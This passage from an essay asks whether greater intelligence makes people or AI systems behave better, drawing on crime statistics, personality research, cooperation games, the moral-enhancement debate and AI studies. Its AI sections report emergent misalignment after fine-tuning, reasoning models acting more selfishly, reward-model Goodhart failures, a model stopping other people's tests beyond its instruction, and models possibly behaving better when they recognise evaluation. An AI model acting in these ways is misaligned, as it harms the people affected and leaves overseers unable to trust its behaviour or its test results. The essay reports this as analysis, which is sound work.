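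The more intelligent men would need a very large advantage in avoiding conviction to explain the Finnish result. If men in the top and bottom grades committed equally many felonies, offenders in the bottom grades would have to be 3.6 times as likely to be convicted, for example 36% of them compared with 10% in the top grades. Frisell and colleagues also note that earlier research found the link in self-reported crimes, which are counted whether or not the police caught the offender. So evasion probably accounts for part of the gap but not all of it.

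In one survey, people with very high IQs reported more offending than a comparison group, the opposite of the usual pattern. Oleson (2016), in *Criminal Genius*, asked 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 whether they had ever committed any of 72 offences, from abusing privileges at work to murder, and compared their answers with those of 756 people whose average IQ was 115.4. For violent crimes, the high-IQ group also reported more arrests but fewer convictions.

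I wouldn't be safe, however, to conclude much about clever people in general from this survey.

The high-IQ group included members of a society for people in the top 0.1%, students at elite universities, and prisoners, who were bound to report a lot of crime. Oleson also surveyed the two groups seven years apart and estimated some IQs from people's education or occupation.

His results for white-collar crime are still useful because the conscript studies provide little evidence about it. The Finnish records stop at age 21, and few people have a chance to falsify a company's accounts by then. In his data, the share of people who admitted to at least one white-collar offence, such as forging a signature or lying on a tax form, rose by about 3 percentage points with each step up in IQ band.

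Stewart-Williams suggests that clever people have fewer criminal convictions because they have more self-control, are better at foreseeing consequences, and have better ways of getting what they want. None of these requires kinder aims. A man might decide not to rob a petrol station because he would lose a good job, without any concern for the cashier.

### Are clever people any nicer?

Personality tests come closer to measuring what people want. Psychologists call three unpleasant traits the "dark triad": Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate people coldly; narcissism, an inflated sense of self-importance; and psychopathy, which combines callousness with impulsive behaviour. O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested two opposite theories about these traits. In the "evil genius" theory, clever people can be nasty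 because they know how to avoid the consequences. In the "compensatory" theory, less clever people manipulate others because they can't succeed in more respectable ways.

A combined analysis of 48 samples, with 10,313 people in total, supported neither theory. The average correlations between intelligence and the three traits were all close to zero, between −0.05 and 0.03. By the formula for Aaronson's "pretty large angle", a correlation of −0.05 gives an angle of about 87 degrees between intelligence and freedom from the trait. Someone of above-average intelligence would then have about a 52% chance of having less of the trait than average.

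The results varied somewhat between groups. Among students, for instance, people with higher intelligence scores were slightly more Machiavellian, while in the general population they were slightly less so. O'Boyle and colleagues also left out prisoners and psychiatric patients, and nearly all their samples came from the United States or Canada. A more basic weakness is that most of the personality tests rely on people's descriptions of themselves. Clever manipulators can tell which answers would make them look bad, and narcissists may sincerely overrate themselves.

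Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, repeated the exercise with 143 studies, many of which used a checklist that a trained assessor fills in. He again found no meaningful link between intelligence and any of the three traits. Intelligence did have a small negative correlation with the impulsive, antisocial side of psychopathy, which fits the conscript studies, since a criminal history counts towards that part of the score. His evidence on the other two traits is much more limited, with only 15 results for each.

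The website Clearer Thinking found somewhat stronger links in a sample of 701 people. Higher IQ went with less narcissism (a correlation of −0.20) and less sadism (−0.24), but not with less Machiavellianism. Even for sadism, IQ accounts for less than 6% of the variation between people, and one sample of this size doesn't outweigh the two larger reviews.

Clever people seem to be about as callous as anybody else, but less likely to end up in court. We would expect this if intelligence mainly changes how well people pursue their aims.

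### Cooperating when it pays

Economists study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) used it in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. Their players earned the following amounts per round, in units that the experimenters later exchanged for money:

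| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | You get 48, partner gets 48 | You get 12, partner gets 50 |
| **You defect** | You get 50, partner gets 12 | You get 25, partner gets 25 |

Whatever the partner does, defecting pays more in that round. But if both players reason this way, they get 25 each instead of 48.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a match lasted four rounds on average. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect and then never cooperates again. If you always cooperate, you can expect 4 × 48 = 192 units. If you defect from the start, you can expect 50 in the first round and 25 in each of the other three, which makes 125. Defecting gains you 2 units in the first round but leaves you with 67 fewer overall.

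Researchers gave students at a British university a reasoning test, then put high and low scorers into separate groups. The groups cooperated about equally often at first. Over many matches, cooperation became almost universal in the high-scoring groups and declined in the low-scoring ones. The gap arose from small differences in how players responded to a partner who had just cooperated.

This is some of the best evidence that intelligence improves conduct, but it doesn't show that clever people are more generous. When the researchers made another round less likely, so that players had less future cooperation to lose, the high-scoring and low-scoring groups no longer differed. The high scorers were apparently better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them. The researchers also couldn't assign the students' scores, so other differences between the students may have contributed.

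Being good at cooperating can also harm outsiders. Two petrol stations on the same road face a prisoner's dilemma when they set their prices. Each would gain by undercutting the other, but both do better if neither does than if both do. Owners who are good at sustaining cooperation will keep their prices high, so their customers will pay more.

### Understanding feelings and understanding ethics

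General reasoning may be the wrong ability to test. Perhaps people who understand emotions treat others better. In *The Jekyll and Hyde of Emotional Intelligence*, Côté and colleagues (2011) examined this by looking at how well people know what works for managing feelings, such as how to calm an angry person.

In the first of two studies, people who cared a lot about being moral behaved more generously in a sharing game, and the link was stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. In the second, Machiavellian people treated their colleagues worse, for instance by embarrassing them in public, and this link was also stronger among those who knew more about managing emotions. The second study relied on people's own reports of their bad behaviour, and neither study can prove that the knowledge caused the difference. But the results are what we would expect if understanding people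 helps both kind and cruel people.

They also suggest that the near-zero correlations in the dark-triad research could come from opposite effects cancelling out. A kind nurse and a spiteful nurse may both understand exactly what embarrasses patients. The kind one uses this to spare their feelings, and the spiteful one uses it to choose the most hurtful remark. If there were equally many nurses of each kind, their understanding would not correlate with how well they treated patients, even though it affected how every patient was treated.

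Moral philosophers should be a favourable case for the view that understanding leads to goodness, since they think about right and wrong for a living. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects on topics including voting, giving to charity, donating blood, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. They checked the answers against other records where they could. The ethicists didn't behave clearly better than both of the other groups on any issue.

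The answers about meat were the most striking. About 60% of the ethicists thought that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten some at their last evening meal, about the same share as in the other groups. Studying ethics had apparently changed their beliefs about eating meat much more than their behavior.

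People who already care about morality may choose to study it, and so may people who find it difficult, so the survey can't show what studying ethics does to a given person. All three groups were also highly educated, so the survey can't show whether a much larger difference in moral understanding would matter. The ethicists seem to behave about as well as their colleagues, unlike the imaginary professor who lets a child drown. But that result is still awkward for anyone who thinks that knowing more about what is right should make people do it.

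### Beyond the human range

The human evidence gives us a slight reason to expect intelligent people not to commit crimes such as burglary, and hardly any reason to expect them to be kind. It would be a mistake to extrapolate from this evidence and conclude that a mind far more intelligent than any human would be harmless.

Greater ability can improve conduct at one level and worsen it at another, even if the agent's aims stay the same. Suppose three shop assistants each have a chance to take $200 from the till, and all of them care only about money. Being caught would cost each of them their job, a loss of $30,000. The first doesn't think about being caught and takes the $200. The second works out that she has a 10% chance of being caught, an expected loss of $3,000, so she leaves the money alone. The third is clever enough to reduce the chance to 0.1%. Her expected loss is only $30, so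 she takes the $200.

Someone who had met only the first two assistants would conclude that intelligence makes people honest. The Finnish graph mostly covers people in the same position as those two, for whom ordinary crime isn't worth the risk. The slight change of direction at the top might reflect cases like the third assistant's, but it is too small to tell.

Most of the reasons clever people stay out of trouble also depend on their being human. They fear prison, care what other people think of them, and can usually earn a good living honestly. Nearly all grew up with people who loved them and feel at least some sympathy for others. A mind that nobody could punish and had never felt sympathy would lack these reasons, however intelligent it was. Yudkowsky's objection to Aaronson applies here too, since all of this evidence comes from humans.

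### More capable machines

AI models are minds, or at least act like minds, that didn't grow up as humans do. *Large-scale Moral Machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) tested 52 models on dilemmas from an earlier online experiment, in which people decided whom a driverless car should spare when its brakes fail, such as an elderly pedestrian or a young passenger. Among the models that anyone can download, the larger ones came closer to the human answers. Newer versions of a model didn't consistently come closer than older ones. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, cite this study and a later one by Takemoto as growing evidence that more capable models agree more with human moral intuitions.

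An AI that agrees with people may still be wrong, since the people in the original experiment tended to favour saving those of higher social status. Agreement is also weak evidence about motives, since an AI that cared only about making paperclips could give the same answers.

Myers and Everett think the correlation results largely from deliberate training. Companies have people rate a model's answers, for example, and then adjust the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. They say a capable model without such training doesn't show the same agreement. They don't estimate how much of the correlation the training explains. Size could also matter, because a larger model may learn more thoroughly from the same training.

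A capable model may also learn a bad lesson thoroughly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. Afterwards, about 20% of its answers to a set of questions unrelated to code were hostile or harmful, including some that recommended enslaving humanity. The original model gave no such answers. The extra training changed the model's apparent values without making it stupid, which supports the view that training matters more to conduct than ability does. However, the researchers chose the questions partly because they brought out the effect, so the 20% figure doesn't measure how the model would behave in ordinary use.

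More reasoning can also make a model less cooperative. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a game in which each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common pool. The experimenters double the pool and divide it equally among all four. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with 200 points. If one player keeps his points while the other three contribute, he ends up with 250 and the others with 150 each.

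GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time, while OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering, contributed only 20% of the time. Li and Shirado found the same tendency in models from other companies and in other games. In repeated games, groups with more reasoning models earned less in total, the opposite of what happened with the British students.

The difference may come from how the models interpreted the task. Someone who reads about a points game in a test may assume that the aim is to get the most points, and a model that reasons more carefully may pursue that aim more consistently. No one gained or lost anything real, and newer models have since replaced both OpenAI models. Still, better problem-solving clearly didn't bring more generous behaviour in this experiment.

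In a more recent case, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. In internal tests, the model had reportedly sometimes done things it wasn't authorised to do. One model can't establish a trend, and the report doesn't show that greater ability caused the problem. But if the report is right, new models don't automatically behave better.

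### What people expect of a smarter mind

Many people expect intelligence and goodness to go together. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with 3,895 participants, and registered their plans in advance so that they couldn't choose their analyses after seeing the results. Four were pilot studies about AI alone. One of these described a machine's help in developing a vaccine as evidence of its intelligence, which may also have made it sound benevolent. The five main studies used more neutral descriptions and compared a machine, OmegaAI, with a man called Tom.

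In Study 1a, 695 people read that experts had found Tom or OmegaAI to be either very high or very low in intelligence, or in morality. They then rated him or it on scales from 1 to 7. Participants rated both Tom and OmegaAI as more moral when they were described as intelligent. The description of intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation in the moral ratings, after allowing for the other factors in the experiment. Participants also thought that an agent described as immoral was less intelligent, especially if the agent was Tom.

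In Study 1b, with 739 people, a pill suddenly raised Tom's intelligence from very low to superhuman, or a breakthrough in machine learning did the same for OmegaAI. Tom's moral rating rose by only about 0.2 points, while OmegaAI's rose by about 1.1.

Participants may have based these results on the agent's knowledge rather than its intentions, since a smarter agent probably does know more about what people consider right and wrong. Studies 2a and 2b therefore separated moral competence (understanding moral norms and being able to predict and explain what is right) from moral motivation (wanting to help people, treat them fairly and avoid harming them). Participants were also told to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had.

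In Study 2a, with 353 people, a description of high intelligence raised both ratings. It accounted for about 50% of the variation in moral competence and 16% in moral motivation, again after allowing for the other factors. In Study 2b, 362 people read about a sudden increase in intelligence. This raised ratings of moral competence by roughly 2.4 points for both Tom and OmegaAI, but it raised ratings of moral motivation by about 1.8 points for OmegaAI and only 0.8 for Tom.

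Study 3 asked 365 people directly how the increase in intelligence would change each trait. They expected a large rise in moral competence and a somewhat smaller one in moral motivation, with little difference between man and machine. The table gives the size of the changes in Studies 2b and 3, in standard deviations:

| Rating | OmegaAI, Study 2b | Tom, Study 2b | OmegaAI, Study 3 | Tom, Study 3 |
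|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral motivation | 1.07 | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Trustworthiness | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Danger | −0.17 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Participants trusted the machine much more once it became intelligent, but their trust in Tom hardly changed. They thought a smarter OmegaAI would be slightly less dangerous in Study 2b but more dangerous in Study 3. Myers and Everett suggest that two effects oppose each other, because a smarter machine can do more harm but people also expect it to have better intentions. In Study 3, people who expected a larger rise in moral motivation also tended to expect more trustworthiness and less danger.

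Myers and Everett call this tendency a "moral illusion", which may be too harsh. The participants knew almost nothing about OmegaAI except how intelligent it was, so it made sense to use even a weak clue. They could also have rated it higher without believing that intelligence guarantees goodness, so they may not have been rejecting the orthogonality thesis, as Myers and Everett acknowledge.

Another problem is that the machine starts with very low intelligence, so it may seem too simple to want anything. Raising it to a superhuman level might make people start to think it has motives, including some good ones. This could help explain why the effect in Studies 1b and 2b was larger for the machine than for Tom. Comparing a clever machine with an even cleverer one would avoid this problem.

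The participants were also nearly all British and were responding to short descriptions, not to machines they had used. In contrast, participants in earlier research by Koverola and colleagues (2022) thought people were less moral if brain technology had given them superhuman intelligence, perhaps because the enhancement seemed unnatural.

The expectation matters even if it is roughly correct for the AI models people use now. If those models behave well mostly because companies trained them to, people who expect good behavior because the models are intelligent will be right only as long as that training continues. Myers and Everett worry that if people think smarter machines are automatically safer, they will be less likely to demand the training and governments less likely to require it.

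## How greater ability can make outcomes worse

A smarter agent can think of more ways to reach its aims and choose better among them. How this affects everyone else depends on how closely those aims match what is good for them. Simple statistics can show how the agent's ability and this match combine.

### Choosing from a longer list

Suppose a restaurant owner thinks up *n* possible menus and picks the one that will make the most profit. A more able owner can think of more menus. A menu's score is its profit, and its true value is how good it would be for everyone it affects. Score and true value follow a joint normal distribution with correlation *r*, and each is scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

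A menu with a score of *s* has an expected true value of *r* times *s*, because the rest of its true value has nothing to do with profit and averages out to zero. The expected true value of the menu she picks is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[V_{\text{chosen}}] = r \times \mathbb{E}[\max(S_1, \dots, S_n)]$$

where $S_1$ to $S_n$ are the scores of her *n* menus.

Diners come back for good food, so *r* may be fairly high for restaurants, say 0.5. A designer of slot machines also picks the most profitable of *n* designs, but much of his profit may come from people who can't stop playing. For him *r* could be negative, say −0.3. The results are as follows:

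| Options considered | Average best score | True value if *r* = 0.5 | True value if *r* = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | −0.46 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | −0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −0.97 |

Greater ability makes the result larger, and *r* determines whether that result is good or bad. The designer does about twice as much harm by considering 1,000 machines as by considering 10, even though he is no greedier. Each tenfold increase in options adds less to the result than the one before.

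These are averages, so a single choice can still have the opposite result. With *r* at 0.5, an owner who considers 10 menus has about a one in five chance of picking one that is worse than average for people. With 1,000 menus, the chance is about one in thirty.

The model's main weakness is that *r* stays the same however long the list gets. In practice, greater ability often brings new kinds of options. The cleverest of the three shop assistants could steal with almost no risk, unlike the other two, so her best option was no longer good for the shop. A value of *r* measured on the options an agent has now may not hold for the options it will have later.

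### When the best score is a mistake

Sometimes an agent wants the right thing but can only measure it badly, as McNamara did with the body count. The score is then the true value plus an error. If the errors are bell-shaped and unrelated to the true value, even a poor measure can be useful. When the correlation between score and true value is 0.5, the errors have three times the variance of the true values, but a longer search for high scores still finds better options.

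The result is different if a few errors are enormous. Suppose a charity has one scholarship and gives it to the applicant with the highest score. The scores are accurate, except that one in every thousand contains a typing mistake that adds a huge random amount. With 10 applicants, the winner's expected merit is 1.52, almost as good as if there were no mistakes. With 100 applicants it rises to 2.27. With 1,000 it falls to 1.19, because there is now a 63% chance of at least one mistake, and the applicant with the biggest mistake wins. With 10,000 it is practically zero, so the charity would do about as well choosing at random.

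Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove more general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value *x* shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function as *x* grows. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, since a few people have thousands of times the average, whereas nobody is even twice as tall as average. They write the score as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value and *X* the error, and ask what the expected value of *V* is among options that score above a threshold *t*.

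Suppose *X* and *V* are independent. If the errors are heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the true values, then

$$\lim_{t \to \infty} \mathbb{E}[V \mid X + V \ge t] = \mathbb{E}[V]$$

In other words, very strict selection ends up no better than no selection. But if large errors become rare fast enough, as they do in a bell curve, and *V* has no upper limit, the expected true value rises without limit as selection gets stricter. This is because an extremely high score is more likely to come from whichever part of the score produces extreme values more often.

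The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Kwa and colleagues consider chatbots, which developers often train to score highly with a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers usually add a penalty for straying too far from the chatbot's original behaviour, hoping to limit the effects of the reward model's errors. This may not help if the errors are heavy-tailed. A chatbot could behave as before 9,999 times out of 10,000 and once produce an answer that the reward model overrates by a million points. Its average score would rise by 100 points and the penalty would be tiny, because nearly all its behaviour would be unchanged, but its answers would be no better.

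They then tested two reward models, one small and one medium-sized, on tens of thousands of texts and also searched for text that would get extreme scores. The results mostly looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. This is good news about those two models, but the evidence is indirect because the tests measured scores, not errors. The reassuring theorem also requires errors to be independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say does not seem to hold in practice. Developers can avoid the problem by capping the reward, so that no single error is worth a million points.

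### Is it easier to do harm than good?

So far a good result and an equally bad one have counted the same. But a chemist who could develop a drug worth a thousand lives might also be able to make a poison that would kill many more. Suppose that a misuse of some ability costs *k* times what a good use gains. If the chance of a good use is *p*, having the ability is worth it on average only if

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

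When *k* is 1, good use only has to be more likely than misuse. When *k* is 9, the probability of good use has to be above 90%, and when *k* is 99, above 99%.

In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, the philosophers Persson and Savulescu (2011) argue that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. Most of their readers have a car and could kill several people on any day by driving into a crowd, but have probably never had a chance to save as many. They compare a life to a house of cards, which falls if one card is taken away and stays up only if nearly all of them are kept in place.

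They first made the claim in 2008, using the example of a gunman who killed 32 people at Virginia Tech within minutes. They wrote that it is almost never possible to save 32 lives in that time. Harris (2010) calls this "manifestly absurd" in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*. Someone who raises the alarm when a school is on fire may save more people than that in less time. In December 2009, a passenger, Jasper Schuringa, jumped on a man trying to set off a bomb on an airliner carrying 290 people. Vaccination wiped out smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people, and its eradication will keep saving lives for as long as the disease stays away.

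Persson and Savulescu don't deny that such rescues happen. They reply that a rescuer has to be in the right place when someone's life is in danger, which is rare and beyond her control, while a driver can do harm whenever he likes. The campaign against smallpox took ten years, had to reach every country, and depended on sophisticated medical research. Spreading a disease on purpose takes less time and knowledge.

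The average effect of giving people cars or knowledge of chemistry depends on how they use them. People have more opportunities to kill than to save, but those opportunities cause harm only when someone takes them, and almost no drivers ever deliberately kill anyone.

Persson and Savulescu's second argument is weaker. They say that a killer deprives his victim of her whole future, but a rescuer can't take credit for all of that future, because it also depends on many other things going right. Yet they define a benefit as making someone better off than she would have been without the action. Suppose a woman of 30 will live to 80 if she survives today. A man who kills her takes 50 years from her, and by their definition a doctor who saves her from certain death gives her 50 years, so the harm and the benefit are equal.

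Their most serious example is Ultimate Harm, an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. They point out that nobody could do as much good, since nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue forever. The same reply applies, because anyone who stops such an act saves what it would have destroyed. But a person can do that much good only if somebody is about to do that much harm. In ordinary circumstances even a brilliant person can't do comparable good, so *k* may well be enormous for abilities that could end civilisation.

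### One person in a million

If *k* is a million, a chance of good use of 99.9% is not nearly enough. An ability can then be dangerous even when almost everyone who has it is decent. Suppose that one person in a million would kill as many people as possible if she knew how. If *N* people know how, and we can treat them as independent of one another, the chance that at least one of them is malign is

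$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

If each person in a group has an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of them does is about 0.1% for a thousand people, 9.5% for 100,000, 63% for a million and over 99.99% for ten million. The chance rises with the size of the group, even though the average person in it is just as harmless.

Even if learning made people kinder, the risk could still grow. Suppose the skill spreads from 100,000 people to a million, and everyone who acquires it becomes half as likely to be malign. The chance of at least one malign person still rises from 9.5% to 39%. The slight link between intelligence and law-abiding behaviour is therefore little comfort here, because the risk depends on the worst person in the group rather than the typical one.

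A malign person may still fail, because she bungles the attempt or her neighbours call the police. More people can also stop her as the skill spreads, and the formula doesn't count them.

### Persson and Savulescu's case for moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu drew a practical conclusion about human enhancement from similar reasoning. Cognitive enhancement is the use of technical means, such as drugs that improve memory, to raise people's mental ability. *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) defines a moral enhancement as one that can be expected to leave a person "with morally better motives than she had previously".

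Their 2008 paper has five steps, which Harris quotes in full. In short:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress, which cognitive enhancement would speed up, lets ever smaller groups harm millions of people.
3. In a population as large as ours, some people are bound to want to do so unless humanity is extensively morally enhanced.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably won't be soon.
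5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and faster progress makes this worse still, until somebody finds an effective moral enhancement and people use it.

They added that if a safe and effective moral enhancement ever exists, it should be compulsory.

Persson and Savulescu extended the argument in a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, lists the dangers the book discusses, which include terrorists, global warming and poverty. Some of these can arise without anyone intending harm. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* distinguishes threats that people created to destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from those that persist because people can't be bothered to change their habits, such as climate change and antibiotic resistance. Persson and Savulescu think our moral psychology suits the small groups in which humans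 lived for most of their history, when nobody could affect anything far away or far in the future. Someone who would never steal from a neighbour may give little thought to emissions that will flood a stranger's house in eighty years.

Andersson objects that moral enhancement won't work for the same reason it is supposed to be desirable. People who are too selfish to give up cheap flights for the sake of strangers may also be too selfish to take a drug that would make them want to.

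Making the drug compulsory would not fully solve this, because the people it is most important to treat have the most reason to avoid it. The treatment would also have to work on about 99 out of every 100 would-be mass murderers. If a million people have a dangerous ability and one person in a million is malign, that share has to fall to about one in a hundred million before the chance that at least one of them is malign drops below 1%. Harris notices the same problem in the wording of the proposal. The stated aim is to eliminate a risk that a single malevolent person is enough to create, but the claim is only that moral enhancement could reduce malevolence.

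### What it costs to wait

Harris objects more generally that slower science also kills people. While we wait for a moral enhancement that may never come, people die of diseases that faster research might have cured. He adds that many disasters, such as asteroid strikes and new diseases, have nothing to do with malice. Others could come from incompetence, and the astronomer Martin Rees has warned that foolish people can now do harm on a global scale. Cognitive enhancement might cure incompetence, which moral enhancement won't do.

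In *The perils of failing to enhance*, Fenton finds a dilemma in Persson and Savulescu's proposal. They acknowledge that moral enhancement by drugs or genetic changes would require great scientific advances. Slowing science down would therefore delay moral enhancement, but speeding it up would help people who might use it to do harm.

Fenton also disputes how Persson and Savulescu weigh the stakes. They compare scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, and say that it would be almost crazy to play. At those odds, the expected gain exceeds the expected loss only if the possible loss is less than twice the possible gain, so the size of the gain matters a great deal. Persson and Savulescu say that progress will add only slightly to our already high quality of life. Fenton answers that a great many people don't have a high quality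 of life. A farmer whose crops keep failing could gain enormously from better science. Progress may also save everyone, for example by providing a way to deal with climate change in time.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that waiting twenty years would cause a million deaths a year, or 20 million in total. The world has about 8 billion people, so a 0.25% chance of killing everybody also amounts to 20 million deaths on average. Waiting would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than a quarter of a percentage point. If future generations count as well, as Persson and Savulescu think they should, a much smaller reduction would be enough. But if Fenton is right that slower science *increases* the risk of extinction, waiting would add to that risk as well as causing the 20 million deaths, so it would be a mistake. The argument depends mainly on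 whether delay raises or lowers the risk, and neither side has an estimate.

Persson and Savulescu reply that their critics have misread them. They said that progress was worse in one respect, not worse overall, and they never proposed pausing cognitive enhancement. Since moral enhancement is urgent and depends on science, it would hardly make sense for them to stop the science. They ask why we can't have both, with some of the faster research going into ways to improve people's motives.

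This position is sensible, but their critics had some grounds for the other reading. Carter and Gordon, in *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, quote the 2008 paper as giving sufficient reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future". Persson and Savulescu went further in *The turn for ultimate harm* (2011), a later reply to Fenton. They speculated that technological development became bad overall about half a century ago, when it first made Ultimate Harm possible, and will stay bad as long as people can't handle such power responsibly.

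In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese propose to escape the dilemma by giving cognitive enhancement first to researchers working on moral enhancement. Once those researchers had produced a safe and effective moral enhancement, anyone else who wanted cognitive enhancement would have to accept the moral one first.

If one person in a million is malign, enhancing a thousand researchers carries a 0.1% chance of including a malign one, compared with 63% for a million members of the public. However, applicants aren't a random sample, because a malign person who wanted to be cleverer would have a strong reason to take up moral-enhancement research. Limiting enhancement to these researchers also depends on keeping the method secret or under control for as long as the research lasts, which could be decades.

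### Knowing better and wanting better

Harris thinks cognitive enhancement is a large part of moral enhancement. He says that racists usually hold false beliefs about the people they dislike, and that education has already reduced racism a great deal. If he is right, a treatment that helps people reason and learn will also improve their conduct.

Persson and Savulescu agree that cognitive enhancement helps, but they don't think it is enough, because people often know what is right and don't do it. Harris himself admits that people have this weakness of will. A man who already knows that his dislike of foreigners is unjustified doesn't need more facts. Persson and Savulescu suspect that xenophobia often persists in people who express polite opinions, and that it resurfaces when resources become scarce. They also point out that drugs can reduce a paedophile's sex drive more effectively than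 any form of cognitive enhancement.

Carter and Gordon dispute the distinction between cognitive and moral enhancement. They say cognitive enhancement should aim at a mind that is doing well as a mind, which takes more than knowing many facts. In one of their examples, Derek spends nearly all his time memorising sports statistics, while his friendships collapse and he can't make everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people, but his intellectual life is going badly because he lacks wisdom. Most writers on wisdom think that nobody can be both wise and wicked. So, on Carter and Gordon's view, really improving people's minds would make them wiser and therefore morally better.

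Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen emotions such as gratitude and justified anger. Many philosophers think emotions consist of judgements, or at least include them. Being angry with someone partly means judging that they have wronged you, so a person who often gets this wrong needs better judgement as well as a better temper. If these philosophers are right, it would make little sense to try to improve people morally without also improving their thinking.

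This second point is convincing, because a well-meaning person who can't tell who has wronged whom will do a lot of damage. The first point has the same drawback as defining intelligence to include good aims. If a company sells a pill that doubles people's memory but doesn't improve their wisdom, Carter and Gordon can say that it isn't cognitive enhancement in the full sense. But people will still buy it, including the one in a million, and that is the pill Persson and Savulescu were worried about.

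Carter and Gordon don't claim that greater understanding guarantees good conduct, and they agree that improving people's moral character is important. They suggest dropping the two labels and asking whether each treatment would lead people to treat one another better, and whether it would make destructive technology easier to use. This seems the most useful proposal in the debate, since it would identify the memory pill as making such technology easier to use even if nobody could agree on how to classify the pill. *The current debate* proposes instead to combine the two kinds of enhancement in a single treatment. That would meet Fenton's objection only if somebody could develop the treatment without first making scientists cleverer.

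The two sides also disagree about freedom. Harris worries that moral enhancement would make it impossible to do wrong, and he sees no virtue in doing what you can't avoid. Persson and Savulescu reply that a person would keep her freedom on either of two views of what freedom requires. If she can be free even though causes fully determine what she does, then a treatment that causes her to do right more often doesn't make her less free. If she is free only because nothing fully determines what she does, then no treatment can be fully effective.

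If morally enhanced people can still choose to do wrong, one in a million of them might, and that was the problem moral enhancement was supposed to solve. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, also defend an imaginary backup they call the God Machine, a computer that predicts people's decisions and blocks only the atrocious ones. They think it would leave people with plenty of freedom, and that preventing harm to victims justifies the loss of the rest.

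### More careful and more dangerous

An agent can become more dangerous as it becomes more capable, even if its motives and judgement also improve. The AI company Anthropic described such a case in its 2026 system card (a long report on a model's tests) for its language model Claude Mythos Preview. In a passage quoted in the post *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it has released so far "by a significant margin", which means roughly that its behaviour comes closest to what the company intends. In the same passage, Anthropic says that the model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any it has released.

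A careful, experienced mountain guide may put her clients in more danger than a careless novice does, because people follow her up much harder mountains. Anthropic uses this analogy to explain how greater ability can make outcomes worse, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reproduces it.

Suppose the novice makes a bad mistake on one trip in 100, but leads only hill walks, where one bad mistake in 1,000 kills somebody. The chance of a death is then one in 100,000 per trip. The expert makes a bad mistake on only one trip in 1,000, but she leads trips on ridges, where one bad mistake in ten is fatal. The chance of a death on her trips is therefore one in 10,000, ten times the novice's.

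In a risk report on the same model, Anthropic says that Mythos Preview is significantly more capable than its earlier models and that people use it more autonomously. It is particularly good at software engineering and cybersecurity, which also makes it better at getting around restrictions, and it sometimes takes worrying steps to get past an obstacle. *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes an example from an earlier version of the model. A researcher asked it to stop one test running on a shared server, and it stopped all the similar tests, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. Nothing suggests deliberate sabotage. An equally careless model that could only answer questions could not have stopped the tests.

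Both halves of the assessment are Anthropic's own judgement of a product it sells. The company is comparing its models on what it can measure, and a model may do better on a test if it knows it is being tested. In the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic still calls Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, and reports some concerning hints that Opus 4.8 was aware of being evaluated. If Mythos Preview also recognised its tests and behaved better as a result, its good results would overstate how careful it is in ordinary use. The claim about risk is also hard to check, because it concerns accidents that haven't happened.

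The same reasoning applies beyond this model. The expected damage is the number of tasks an agent takes on, times the share that go wrong, times the average harm per failure. If an agent becomes half as likely to fail but takes on five times as many tasks, and each failure does twice as much harm, the expected damage is five times as great. These factors are linked, because people give an agent more tasks, trust it with riskier ones, and check it less often when it has been reliable so far.

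## What thinking faster adds, and what it costs

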